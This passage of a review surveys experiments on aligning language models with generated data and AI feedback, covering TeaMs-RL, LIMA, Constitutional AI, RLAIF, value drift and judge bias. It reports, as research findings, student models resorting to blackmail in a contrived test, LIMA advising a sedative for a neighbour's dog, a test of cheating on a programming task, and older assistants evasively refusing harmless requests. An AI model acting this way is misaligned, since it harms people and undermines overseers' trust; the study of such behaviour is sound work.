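The trained policy then guides the teacher, which Gu and colleagues call the expert LLM (they used ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4), in rewriting instructions from Alpaca. The teacher rewrites each instruction up to six times and answers the rewritten versions. In one example, "Build a bridge between two islands" became a request for a diagram of an underwater tunnel system that links many island chains, copes with water pressure, has good ventilation, and keeps costs and environmental disruption low. The first dataset had 17,878 pairs and took 35,756 queries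 to ChatGPT, one for each instruction and one for each answer. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 model on it, and later added more pairs.

| Model | Base model | Pairs used for fine-tuning | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-7b | Llama 1 | 70,000 | 50.17 | 75.6 |
| TeaMs-RL | Llama 1 | 17,878 | 54.35 | 77.1 |
| TeaMs-RL | Llama 1 | 19,395 | 55.89 | 78.35 |
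| TeaMs-RL | Llama 1 | 21,396 | 56.74 | 78.59 |
| Llama-2-chat-7b (with human feedback) | Llama 2 | – | 53.07 | 77.74 |

ARC consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to general requests, the TeaMs-RL model had a win rate of 13%, compared with 4.84% for WizardLM-7b.

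### What the TeaMs-RL scores leave open

Gu and colleagues present the comparison with Llama-2-chat as evidence that a model trained on instruction data doesn't need human feedback. The two models differ in pretraining and instruction data as well as in human feedback, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one. A direct test would be to fine-tune one base model on the generated data, apply preference training to a copy of the fine-tuned model, and compare the two. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try adding a human feedback stage.

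ARC and HellaSwag are also poor tests of the benefits of human feedback. Both test knowledge that a model mostly learns in pretraining, and developers don't collect preference labels to improve a model's school science. Preference training can even lower such scores, as OpenAI found with InstructGPT. A model trained without human feedback could score higher on both benchmarks than one trained with it and still be more willing to help with a crime.

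AlpacaEval comes closer to measuring what users want, but model judges are often biased toward long answers, and the TeaMs-RL model wrote long ones. When asked for one way to open a jar, it gave four, while WizardLM-7b gave two in far fewer words.

The comparison with WizardLM also has problems. Gu and colleagues put WizardLM's dataset at 250,000 pairs, about 14 times the size of theirs, but the WizardLM paper reports training on 70,000, about four times as many as theirs. TeaMs-RL uses fewer queries almost entirely because it makes fewer instructions, since it used 2 calls for each instruction it kept, compared with about 2.5 for WizardLM. The teachers may also have differed, because the WizardLM paper names only GPT-3.5 as the model that generated its data, while Gu and colleagues also used GPT-4. Testing whether the learned policy helped would require comparing it with random rewriting,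 using the same dataset size and teacher.

The reward does not measure values. The policy gets the full reward whenever the reviewer finds a difference, whether the new instruction is harder, off-topic or harmful, and the reviewer doesn't look at the answers. Whatever values the data contains come from the teacher, and they may enter through the requests as well as the answers. Gu and colleagues print 14 examples of rewriting, and in four of them ChatGPT added an environmental condition to a request that had nothing to do with the environment. A request for a unique use of a rubber band becomes one for an eco-friendly use, and a plan to bring more customers into a shop has to consider its ecological consequences. The rewriting prompt asked only for one more constraint, so the environmental content came from ChatGPT. Fourteen examples are too few to establish a pattern, and many people would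 welcome this one.

The only test related to safety was about privacy. It used a membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. The attack scored 0.47 against the TeaMs-RL model and 0.72 against a baseline trained on 44,000 samples, measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means guessing. The test did not measure how the model treats people or handles dangerous requests.

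Gu and colleagues begin by suggesting that doing without human annotators could reduce the biases that annotators introduce. By the end, they leave open whether data from expert LLMs matches human values well enough or "inherits human value deficiencies, such as biases".

### A thousand chosen examples

ChatGPT, the teacher behind the TeaMs-RL data, had itself been trained with human feedback. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used neither a teacher model nor a human feedback stage. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples whose answers people had written. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves.

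Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 requests. They rated LIMA's answers equal or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, which had been trained with human feedback, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. LIMA also beat a LLaMA model of the same size that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 generated examples. Zhou and colleagues explain these results with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use when responding to users.

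In further tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, a filter for answer quality raised the average helpfulness rating by half a point on a six-point scale. Increasing the amount of filtered data up to 16-fold did not raise it at all. This offers a simpler explanation for part of TeaMs-RL's success. If a few thousand good examples are enough, a dataset of 18,000 can match one of 70,000 without a clever method for choosing the rewrites. (Gu and colleagues did find gains from more data, but on ARC and HellaSwag rather than on helpfulness.)

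LIMA's safety results were weaker. The training set included 13 toxic or malicious requests with carefully written full or partial refusals. LIMA responded safely to 24 of the 30 sensitive requests in the test set, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. With so few requests, the true rate for malicious ones could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. LIMA refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it tended to fail when the bad intent was implicit. When one user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog and asked what would "look natural", LIMA recommended a sedating antihistamine and gave dosage guidelines.

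That failure counts against a strong reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis. LIMA had learned how to word a refusal but had not reliably learned when to refuse. More refusal examples might have fixed this, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether a preference stage would have done better. They say that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, and that an adversarial request or an unlucky sample can often lead to a weak answer.

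LIMA's data also reflected human preferences. Zhou and colleagues took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange and used the top answer only if its score was at least 10. Readers of the site had already compared the answers and voted. LIMA shows that a developer can do without a reward model and a second round of training, but it relied on human judgement throughout, from the forum votes to the researchers' own choices.

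### What students copied from ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied the more common case, in which a student model learns from a teacher trained with human feedback. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, most of them from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

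The students did worse on questions with checkable answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 after imitation, and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT used a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% agreement between two ChatGPT answers. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the base model's answers and 98% of the student's.

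Crowd workers often missed the errors because the answers were fluent and confident. If the same workers had supplied preferences for a human feedback stage, they would often have rewarded confident mistakes. GPT-4 showed the same overall trend when it judged the answers, so replacing the workers with a model would not have solved the problem.

Imitation improved students much more on the kinds of questions their data covered, and elsewhere it did little or even made them worse. When Gudibande and colleagues generated 6,000 examples in the style of Natural Questions and trained on those, the scores rose to 22 and 27. The same may hold for conduct, so that a student trained on many examples of ChatGPT refusing to write an insult would be more likely to refuse than one trained only on recipes and Python code.

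Students trained on more ChatGPT data did produce less toxic output, because they had learned to abstain as ChatGPT did. The team measured this with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations, and scored the results with an automatic classifier. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to abstain, and the students acquired the habit without any human feedback of their own. This is the best evidence from these early experiments that a teacher can pass on some of what its developer paid people to teach it. Evol-Instruct's filter would have removed many of the short apologies from which students learn this habit.

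The toxicity test covers only part of harmlessness. A student model can decline to continue offensive text and still, like LIMA, miss the harmful intent behind a polite question about dogs. Gudibande and colleagues also write that imitation models "inherit the weaknesses and biases" of the models they copy. They list this among the method's technical limits but report no bias test to support it.

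### Which stage sets a model's values

Those experiments compare finished models, so they can't separate the contributions of the two stages. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured the same models repeatedly during both. They put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to each saved version of a model and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Each topic had 50 questions and so 250 answers. If $p_s(q,i)$ is the probability that answer $i$ to question $q$ takes stance $s$, the model's score for that stance is the average

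$$\bar{p}_s = \frac{1}{250} \sum_{q=1}^{50} \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_s(q,i).$$

The three averages for support, neutrality and opposition make up the model's expressed value on the topic. Drift is the change in one of these averages between two points in training. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

Supervised fine-tuning shifted the models' stances early in training, and often by a large amount. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on either Alpaca's data or WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. Neither dataset was compiled to teach a view on immigration, but with WildChat, the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on that topic rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak within the first 9% of training. With Alpaca's data, the same model's probability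 of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the stances in the data. On related topics, 72.3% of the WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues link Alpaca's slant to a known tendency of generated data to favor agreeable answers. But a language model also wrote the answers in WildChat, in response to requests from real users, so either the teacher model or the requests could have caused the difference. In both cases the student model took on a stance that its developer had not chosen.

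The second stage usually had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues trained the fine-tuned models on two popular preference datasets with PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. On climate change, training on one of the datasets raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, more than the 0.15 that Alpaca's data added on immigration. Most of the other shifts they list were around 0.1 or less. They describe the drift from this stage as minimal or absent, which is a little too strong given their own numbers.

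The researchers attribute the small shifts to the data. In both preference datasets, the chosen and rejected answers mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. For example, a judge who picks the better-written of two neutral answers about abortion expresses no view on abortion. To test this explanation, they had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 requests. They then trained on these pairs, marking the supporting answers as preferred in some runs and the opposing answers in others.

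The results depended on the algorithm. On immigration, PPO again barely changed the smaller Llama model's support (0.00 and −0.02), probably because it penalises drift from the first-stage model. Loosening the penalty allowed larger shifts. When the preferred side was support, which the model already leaned towards, DPO shifted it by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when that was the preferred side.

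Dropping an ordinary preference dataset may have little effect on the values a model expresses, because such data hardly addresses them. The instruction data has already set most of the model's stance by then, and if a teacher model wrote that data, later stages are unlikely to correct that stance. Feedback could do so if people compared answers that really differed in values. Skipping the second stage could still make a model less safe, because a model could learn there to refuse requests for a weapon even if its opinions on immigration stayed the same.

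*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026) tested safety directly. An interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning on Gemini's usual data, then compared them with the released models. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless ones, and cheating on a programming task. The team also ran automatic raters on the models' answers to 50,000 anonymised user requests. It called the results "remarkably similar" across the tests and said it had not expected this.

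The team warns against extending the finding to other model families, or even to later versions of Gemini. A follow-up by the same team traces some of Gemini's traits to the teacher model that produced the fine-tuning answers. If that teacher had been through reinforcement learning, the "supervised only" models had learned indirectly from its results. The ablation also removed every later stage at once, not just training on human preferences. The result is good evidence that the last stages of training add little to Gemini's measured safety, but weak evidence that Gemini would be as safe if no model in its line had ever received human feedback.

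That follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, separated the teacher's effect from that of the requests, which Bhatia and colleagues could not do. The team took 10,000 requests from the fine-tuning data of Olmo, an open model, and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, each time with answers from a different source. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student expressed doubt that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. With Olmo's original answers to the same requests, both traits largely disappeared. A third trait, expressing distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, hardly depended on the teacher.

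Students generally scored higher where their teachers did, but the levels differed. Students were less confused about the date than their teachers and more prone to blackmail. A student that imitates its teacher perfectly can't exceed it on the requests in its data, but the blackmail scenario was not among them, so the student had to generalise. The team guesses that the student had picked up a readiness to role-play, which carried over to the scenario.

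Deleting the 540 requests that led either source to role-play from the Gemini-written data had almost no effect on blackmail, but keeping the requests and substituting Olmo's answers removed the behaviour. Conversely, in data otherwise written by Olmo's teachers, adding Gemini's answers to just 89 requests that one of the sources had refused increased blackmail.

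## Experiments that let a model give the feedback

A developer can also keep the second stage and replace only the people who compare the answers with a model. This takes more work than stopping after supervised fine-tuning, but the student gets feedback on its own answers. The developer still has to decide what the judging model should look for and when to trust its judgements without a person checking them.

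### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without asking people which answers were harmful. They started from a model that Anthropic had trained on human feedback for helpfulness alone, so it tended to comply with dangerous requests too. The supervised stage had four steps:

1. The helpful model answers a request meant to draw out harmful behaviour. Crowd workers had written 42,496 of these requests, and a pretrained model generated another 140,335.
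2. The program draws one of 16 written principles at random and asks the model to criticise its own answer by it.
3. The model rewrites the answer in light of the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 run four times for each request, with a new draw each time.
4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests that people had written.

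In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the helpful model recommends an app. The model then writes a critique of its answer, pointing out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and revises the answer to advise against it.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request. Another model, usually a pretrained one, acts as a judge and chooses between the answers according to a principle. Under one principle, it looks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label is the probability that the judge gives to each answer, so a hesitant judgement counts for less than a confident one. When the researchers had the judge reason step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant learned to give extreme answers. They fixed this by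 limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

In Constitutional AI, the judge model made all 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness. People made all 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness, so human labels still made up about 43% of the reward model's data. People also wrote the principles and the worked examples that showed the model how to criticise, revise and compare.

Crowd workers then talked to pairs of models and chose the better answer at each turn. They judged the new assistant more harmless than one that Anthropic had trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The new assistant was also almost never evasive, whereas the older one often replied that it could not answer.

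Part of this advantage may come from a change in instructions. When Anthropic collected its human labels on harmlessness, it asked workers to pick the more harmless answer, and they often rewarded evasion. For the final test, it told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The older assistant was trained on the earlier labels, and Anthropic did not collect new ones for it. Still, model feedback made the policy on evasion easier to change, because Anthropic could rewrite a few sentences instead of collecting another round of human labels.

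AI feedback also caused faults. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh towards some users and put stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most of its answers to harmful requests. A person had to notice the problem before Bai and colleagues could rewrite some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### The same pairs labelled by people and by a model

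In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner comparison at Google. They took public datasets in which people had chosen between two answers and had a language model, PaLM 2 L, label the same pairs. Such models can favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train the much smaller PaLM 2 XS by reinforcement learning. Apart from the labels' source, the main difference between the two setups was that the AI labels were probabilities and the human labels were plain choices.

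People judged the results:

| Task and measure | AI feedback | Human feedback | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts: preferred to the supervised model | 71% | 73% | – |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the supervised model | 63% | 64% | – |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

The small gaps on summaries and helpful dialogue are not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, the AI-feedback model won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. The lead on harmlessness is statistically significant. PaLM 2 L had been trained to follow instructions but had not been through reinforcement learning, so these results do not depend on a judge already trained with the usual human feedback stage.

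The harmlessness result is surprising because people rated the trained model as safer even though the AI judge, PaLM 2 L, agreed with the human labels on only about 70% of the harmlessness pairs. One likely reason is noise in the human labels, which would lower agreement even if the AI judge were right. Agreement with individual labels is therefore a poor guide to how well the trained model will behave.

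Lee and colleagues also report that PaLM 2 L matched the human choice on 78% of the summary pairs, while human annotators agree with each other 73–77% of the time. That comparison favors the model, because its test set contained only pairs that annotators had been highly confident about. On the same pairs, agreement with human choices fell to 73.8% for the mid-sized PaLM 2 and 62.7% for the smallest.

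Even so, the smallest model could improve by judging itself. In a direct version of the method, there is no reward model. The judge reads an answer and gives a probability to each grade from 1 to 10, and the answer's score is the average grade,

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x),$$

which the program then rescales to lie between −1 and 1. For helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues used the same copy of PaLM 2 XS as the judge and as the model to be trained. People preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 66% of the time.

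Combining AI labels with human ones gave no improvement over human labels alone. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still cited this experiment in 2026 for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. People mostly want the same things from such tasks, and the experiment did not test for social bias or for whose values the models expressed. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment, because the labeling model's biases can pass to the model trained on its labels.

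### Preferences from a rule of thumb

In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) labelled most of their answer pairs by assuming that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt writes better answers. These labels required no judge. Their model is called ALMoST.

1. A model generates 10,000 requests by the Self-Instruct recipe. Five versions of the pretrained LLaMA answer each one, from a 30-billion-parameter model with three carefully written example conversations down to a 7-billion-parameter model with one.
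2. The program ranks the five answers in that fixed order, without reading them.
3. Filters remove pairs where the rule has probably failed. They discard answers with phrases such as "I don't know" and pairs in which the supposedly better answer is too short. They also drop a pair if a second reward model, trained on 20,000 pairs from forums such as Stack Exchange, disagrees with the ranking. This leaves about 13,000 comparisons, which train the main reward model.
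4. The 30-billion-parameter model writes four answers to each request, and the reward model picks the best. Supervised fine-tuning on about 20,000 of these examples produces the first version of ALMoST, with 7 billion parameters.
5. PPO trains that version further against the same reward model.

On 80 test questions, people preferred ALMoST to Alpaca 55.0% of the time. Against Dolly-v2, which its developer had fine-tuned on 15,000 human-written examples, they preferred ALMoST 58.5% of the time according to the paper's abstract and 58.8% according to its results section. The second stage alone made less difference. The PPO version beat the supervised version on 37.5% of the questions and tied on 36.3%, or about 30 wins to 21 losses, a gap that could easily be chance.

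ALMoST comes closer than Alpaca to showing what a model can learn when neither it nor its teachers have had human feedback, because only plain pretrained models wrote its answers. Kim and colleagues also tested whether models could pick the more harmless of two answers. ALMoST picked it 60.3% of the time and Alpaca 53.4%, barely better than guessing. Vicuna, a student of the same size trained on ChatGPT's answers, reached 72.4%. The benchmark has only 221 questions, so these gaps come from a small number of answers, but they are in the expected direction, since the rule of thumb contains nothing about harm and ChatGPT had learned about harm from people.

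The filter on "I don't know" may also have lowered ALMoST's honesty score, which fell from 65.6% to 62.3% after PPO, because this benchmark counts admitting uncertainty as part of honesty. The method still relied on some human judgement. People wrote the example conversations, forum users had voted on the answers used for the second reward model, and the rule itself came from earlier findings about which models people prefer.

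### Written values in place of labels

In *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) made training data from two existing documents that state values, IBM's 46-page business conduct guidelines and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A program cut each document into passages. For the instruction data, a teacher model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, wrote questions about each passage and answered them from the text. For the preference data, the teacher first decided whether a passage contained any values. If it did, the teacher wrote a question, one answer faithful to the passage and one that contradicted it.

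No one has to compare these two answers, because the teacher wrote one to be wrong. The answers in each pair also differ in values by design, unlike those in the ordinary preference data that Bhatia and colleagues examined. The IBM document alone produced about 123,000 question-and-answer pairs and 164,000 preference pairs.

The student was Mistral-7B-Instruct, and a model judge, Prometheus-2, compared it with the alternatives. The student's average win rate on the IBM questions was 60.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 61.5% after preference training. On the human rights questions, it was 64.9% and 64.0%. The reported margins of error are 6 or 7 points, so the preference stage made no measurable difference. A baseline that trained on the raw text and looked up the relevant passage for each question had win rates of 52.4% on the IBM questions and 49.7% on the human rights questions.

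Padhi and colleagues considered a human study infeasible. They also scored how closely the answers matched reference answers, but those came from held-out data that the same teacher had generated. A high score therefore means that the student's answers fit Mixtral's interpretation of the document, which may differ from that of IBM's compliance staff.

*Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) uses a much shorter written standard, a principle such as "best for humanity". The judge model first writes its own answer to the request, then criticises the candidate answers by comparing them with its own, and then chooses between them. The judges were 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama2-Chat, and the models trained on their choices improved on benchmarks. Meta had trained Llama2-Chat on human feedback, so the short principle may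 have drawn on preferences that the judge had already learned from people.

In all these designs except ALMoST, people write down their values and a model applies them to thousands of cases, which makes the values easier to inspect. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of private labels, while anyone can read 16 principles and object to one. They chose their principles ad hoc and wrote that a larger set of stakeholders should help revise them.

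A model that applies a principle has to interpret it, though. "Best for humanity" does not settle how to answer a question about euthanasia, so the model judging the answers relies on its own leanings. A longer list of principles leaves less room for this, but perhaps only slightly less. In Bai and colleagues' tests, adding principles had no significant effect on how harmless the revised answers were. This may be because many of the principles were near-duplicates, but the model may also have relied mainly on what it already took "harmful" to mean. A human labeller can also reject an answer for a reason that nobody thought to write down.

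### Gains that come from a stronger teacher

When a model improves after AI feedback, the improvement may come from somewhere other than the feedback. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that many open models got their first-stage answers from GPT-3.5 and their feedback from the stronger GPT-4. The second stage was the student's first contact with the better model. To see whether that explained the gain, they fine-tuned several pretrained models on about 46,000 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations, in four ways:

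| First stage | Second stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's answers to all requests | None | Starting point |
| GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of requests | GPT-4's feedback on the other 90% | Often more than 10 points better |
| GPT-4's answers to all requests | None | As good as or better than GPT-3.5's answers plus GPT-4's feedback |
| GPT-4's answers to 10% of requests | GPT-4's feedback on the other 90% | Little or no better than GPT-4's answers alone |

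The scores are win rates against text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, judged by GPT-4. The smallest Llama model gained much less from GPT-4's feedback than the others. The pattern was otherwise the same when Claude, Anthropic's model, replaced GPT-4 as teacher, critic and judge.

Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers of known quality. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile, and the student's on the 40th. A student that imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers ends up near the teacher's level, while one that receives perfect feedback on 500,000 pairs of its own answers improves but stays well below it. Its pairs rarely include good answers for the feedback to reinforce. The mathematics of the second stage shows the same limit. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer whose reward is 0.5 higher than the alternatives becomes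 $e^5$, or about 150, times as likely relative to them. If the student gave that answer once in a million times, it will still give it less than once in 6,000. But feedback can take a student past its teacher if the student sometimes writes better answers than the teacher does, because feedback can reinforce those answers specifically, which imitation alone cannot do.

Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that human feedback is equally dispensable. People find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so their comparisons contain information that their own answers lack. A strong language model can write a good answer about as easily as it can judge one, and often at lower cost, because a judge has to read two answers. When a strong model writes the first-stage data, one of the main reasons for the second stage therefore disappears, at least for following instructions.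 The experiment did not measure harm or bias, and both GPT-4 and Claude had already been through preference training.

AI feedback can also improve a model without a stronger teacher. Lee and colleagues used the same copy of PaLM 2 XS as student and judge, and human evaluators still preferred the result. The case against AI feedback is that a developer with access to a stronger model can often gain as much by training on that model's answers.

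### Judges that favour related models

Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to write answers, compare answers and grade the trained student models. Using one model for several of these roles is common. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the set-up that made preference labels cheap was later used for evaluation and, more recently, for rewards based on written grading criteria.

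*Preference Leakage* (2025) measured bias in judges related to the model that generated the student's training data. In the main experiment, each judge clearly favoured its own student. The bias was larger for smaller students and for certain types of question, and hardest to detect on subjective questions.

A plausible reason is that a model finds text like its own convincing, and a student's answers resemble its teacher's. In the Bradley-Terry model, this adds a bonus $b$ to the reward gap between two answers:

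$$P(\text{judge picks its own student}) = \sigma(\Delta r + b).$$

If two students are equally good and $b = 0.4$, the judge picks the related student 60% of the time. If people would choose the related student only 45% of the time, the judge picks it 55% of the time, so the worse model appears better.

This weakens one half of Sharma and colleagues' result. GPT-4 may have given higher scores to the students fine-tuned on its answers because they had copied its text, while the students that combined GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's feedback had copied only GPT-3.5's. Sharma and colleagues thought that using the same judge for training and testing would instead favour AI feedback. The other half, that feedback adds little once GPT-4 has written the first-stage answers, is safer because the students trained with and without feedback had all learned from GPT-4's text.

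Padhi and colleagues' evaluation has a similar problem. Their judge was a version of Prometheus-2 fine-tuned from Mixtral, which was also the teacher. TeaMs-RL's win rate on AlpacaEval deserves the same caution, since its training data came from OpenAI's models and AlpacaEval's usual judge is GPT-4.

A judge related to the teacher can miss faulty values as well as inflate scores. If the teacher treats a stereotype as harmless, the student may repeat it and the judge may rate the answer highly, so the test misses the fault. An unrelated judge reduces this risk, but it may have the same fault because models from different companies learn from much of the same web text. Human evaluators, whom Bai, Lee, Kim and their colleagues all used, avoid the bias that comes from shared training, though a confident style can mislead them too.

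### How small the human share can be

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, gradually replaced human training examples with generated ones, keeping the total fixed. In each of their eight datasets, a model either checks a claim against a text or answers questions about the text. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples usually reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% caused a steep drop on almost all the datasets.

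When Ashok and May trained models on sets of 5,000 examples, including 125 human ones (2.5%) gave reliably better results than including none. On one of the datasets, adding 200 human examples helped as much as adding about 17,000 generated ones. GPT-3.5 wrote the generated examples in the main experiment, and the pattern also held with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human data also helped when the training and test data came from different datasets, which suggests that the human examples didn't merely teach the quirks of a particular test set.

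Ashok and May measured accuracy and overlap with reference answers, not values, so their 90% threshold does not carry over to alignment. The threshold also varies with the task. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), models trained on generated solutions to programming problems performed about as well as models trained on human solutions. Code suits generated data because tests can catch mistakes. Ashok and May cite earlier research on text classification, which found that generated data was less useful for more subjective tasks. If that holds more widely, training data about values needs a larger share of human examples than data about facts or code.

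For preference data, the best recent evidence comes from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*. Their method asks people only about the comparisons that a model has probably got wrong:

1. A general-purpose model labels every pair, following a task description, the user's principles and a few examples.
2. The program trains a reward model on these labels and sorts the pairs by the reward gap between the answer that the labelling model chose and the one it rejected.
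3. A large positive gap means that the label fits the overall pattern, and the program keeps it. If the gap is strongly negative, the program reverses the label automatically. People label pairs from the doubtful region in between.
4. The program trains a new reward model on the corrected labels together with those it trusts, and repeats the process.

With 6–7% of the human labelling effort, this process matched a fully human-labelled dataset on both Reddit summaries and Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. Models trained with DPO on its data outperformed those trained on the full set of human labels, perhaps because the process also removes some human mistakes. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) uses a simpler method, training a small model on a human-labelled portion of the data and having it label the rest.

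The human shares in these experiments are not directly comparable, because people contributed different things:

| Experiment | Human share | Outcome | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 43% of comparisons, all on helpfulness | More harmless than with human labels for both qualities | Crowd workers' choices |
| Lee and colleagues | No labels in the AI-feedback version | Level with human labels, or better on harmlessness | Human preferences and harm ratings |
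| Xu and colleagues | 6–7% of the labelling effort | Level with full human labelling | Agreement with human labels, and the trained models' performance |
| Ashok and May | 10% of training examples | Small loss, but a steep drop below that share | Task scores |

Bai, Lee, Xu and their colleagues measured something closer to values than Ashok and May did, but they mostly pooled the judgements into one standard of what people prefer. None of the four experiments compared the models' values with those of different groups of people.

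Targeted correction can also miss a consistent bias in the labelling model. Xu and colleagues' method looks for labels that break the model's usual pattern, but a consistent bias is part of that pattern, so the affected pairs get large positive gaps and the program keeps them. As a safeguard, people check a sample of the most confident labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. Among 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 checks, and a bias affecting 1% of the pairs would turn up in about one of them. To find such a bias, a developer would have to send people some pairs chosen by topic, including some the model labels confidently.

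Sending only the hard cases to people also assumes that human judgement is more reliable on those cases, but a reward model trained on human labels often is not. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that such reward models generalise poorly to unfamiliar inputs, and that strong model judges that reason before deciding do better. These judges need too much computation to score every answer during reinforcement learning, so the paper proposes consulting one only when the reward model is uncertain. People can still label the unfamiliar cases themselves, and a reward model trained on their old labels cannot replace those new labels.

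## Experiments that trace social bias through generated data

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured whether a student model treats women and men alike, and people from different cultures alike, which win rates and harm scores do not show. They varied the share of the training data written by a language model, then tested how the trained model handled biographies, salaries, job candidates and stories. They use "bias inheritance" to mean that fine-tuning on generated data can pass on the generating model's biases and strengthen them.

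### Varying the share of generated text

Let $D_0$ be a set of human-written examples and $D_a$ a set that the model $f$ has generated. Li and colleagues fine-tune $f$ on both sets together and define the bias ratio as

$$\gamma = \frac{|D_a|}{|D_0| + |D_a|}.$$

This ratio is the same as the generated share $g$ in the mixture formula. Every generated example counts as biased, whatever it contains. The experiments used ratios of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50%.

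In the main experiments, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the data and then learned from it. The gender training set had 3,600 examples, each a short biography with a question about the person's profession. The human-written biographies came from the web and covered architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers, with equal numbers of men and women. The culture training set covered Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures. Its 2,833 examples were based on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions and answers. Li and colleagues call the human-written data unbiased, but web biographies may describe men and women differently even when the numbers are equal.

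To introduce bias, they changed the request that the model received. A contextual request describes one person, while a contrastive request makes the model choose between two. An explicit request states the person's gender, age or culture, and an implicit one gives only a name. Explicit requests mention either a single trait or several at once (intersectional). A name already hints at both gender and culture, so there are six types rather than eight:

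| Bias type | Example of a requested biography |
|---|---|
| Contextual, single, explicit | A female professor |
| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | A male professor of 40 with a Portuguese background |
| Contextual, implicit | Someone called João |
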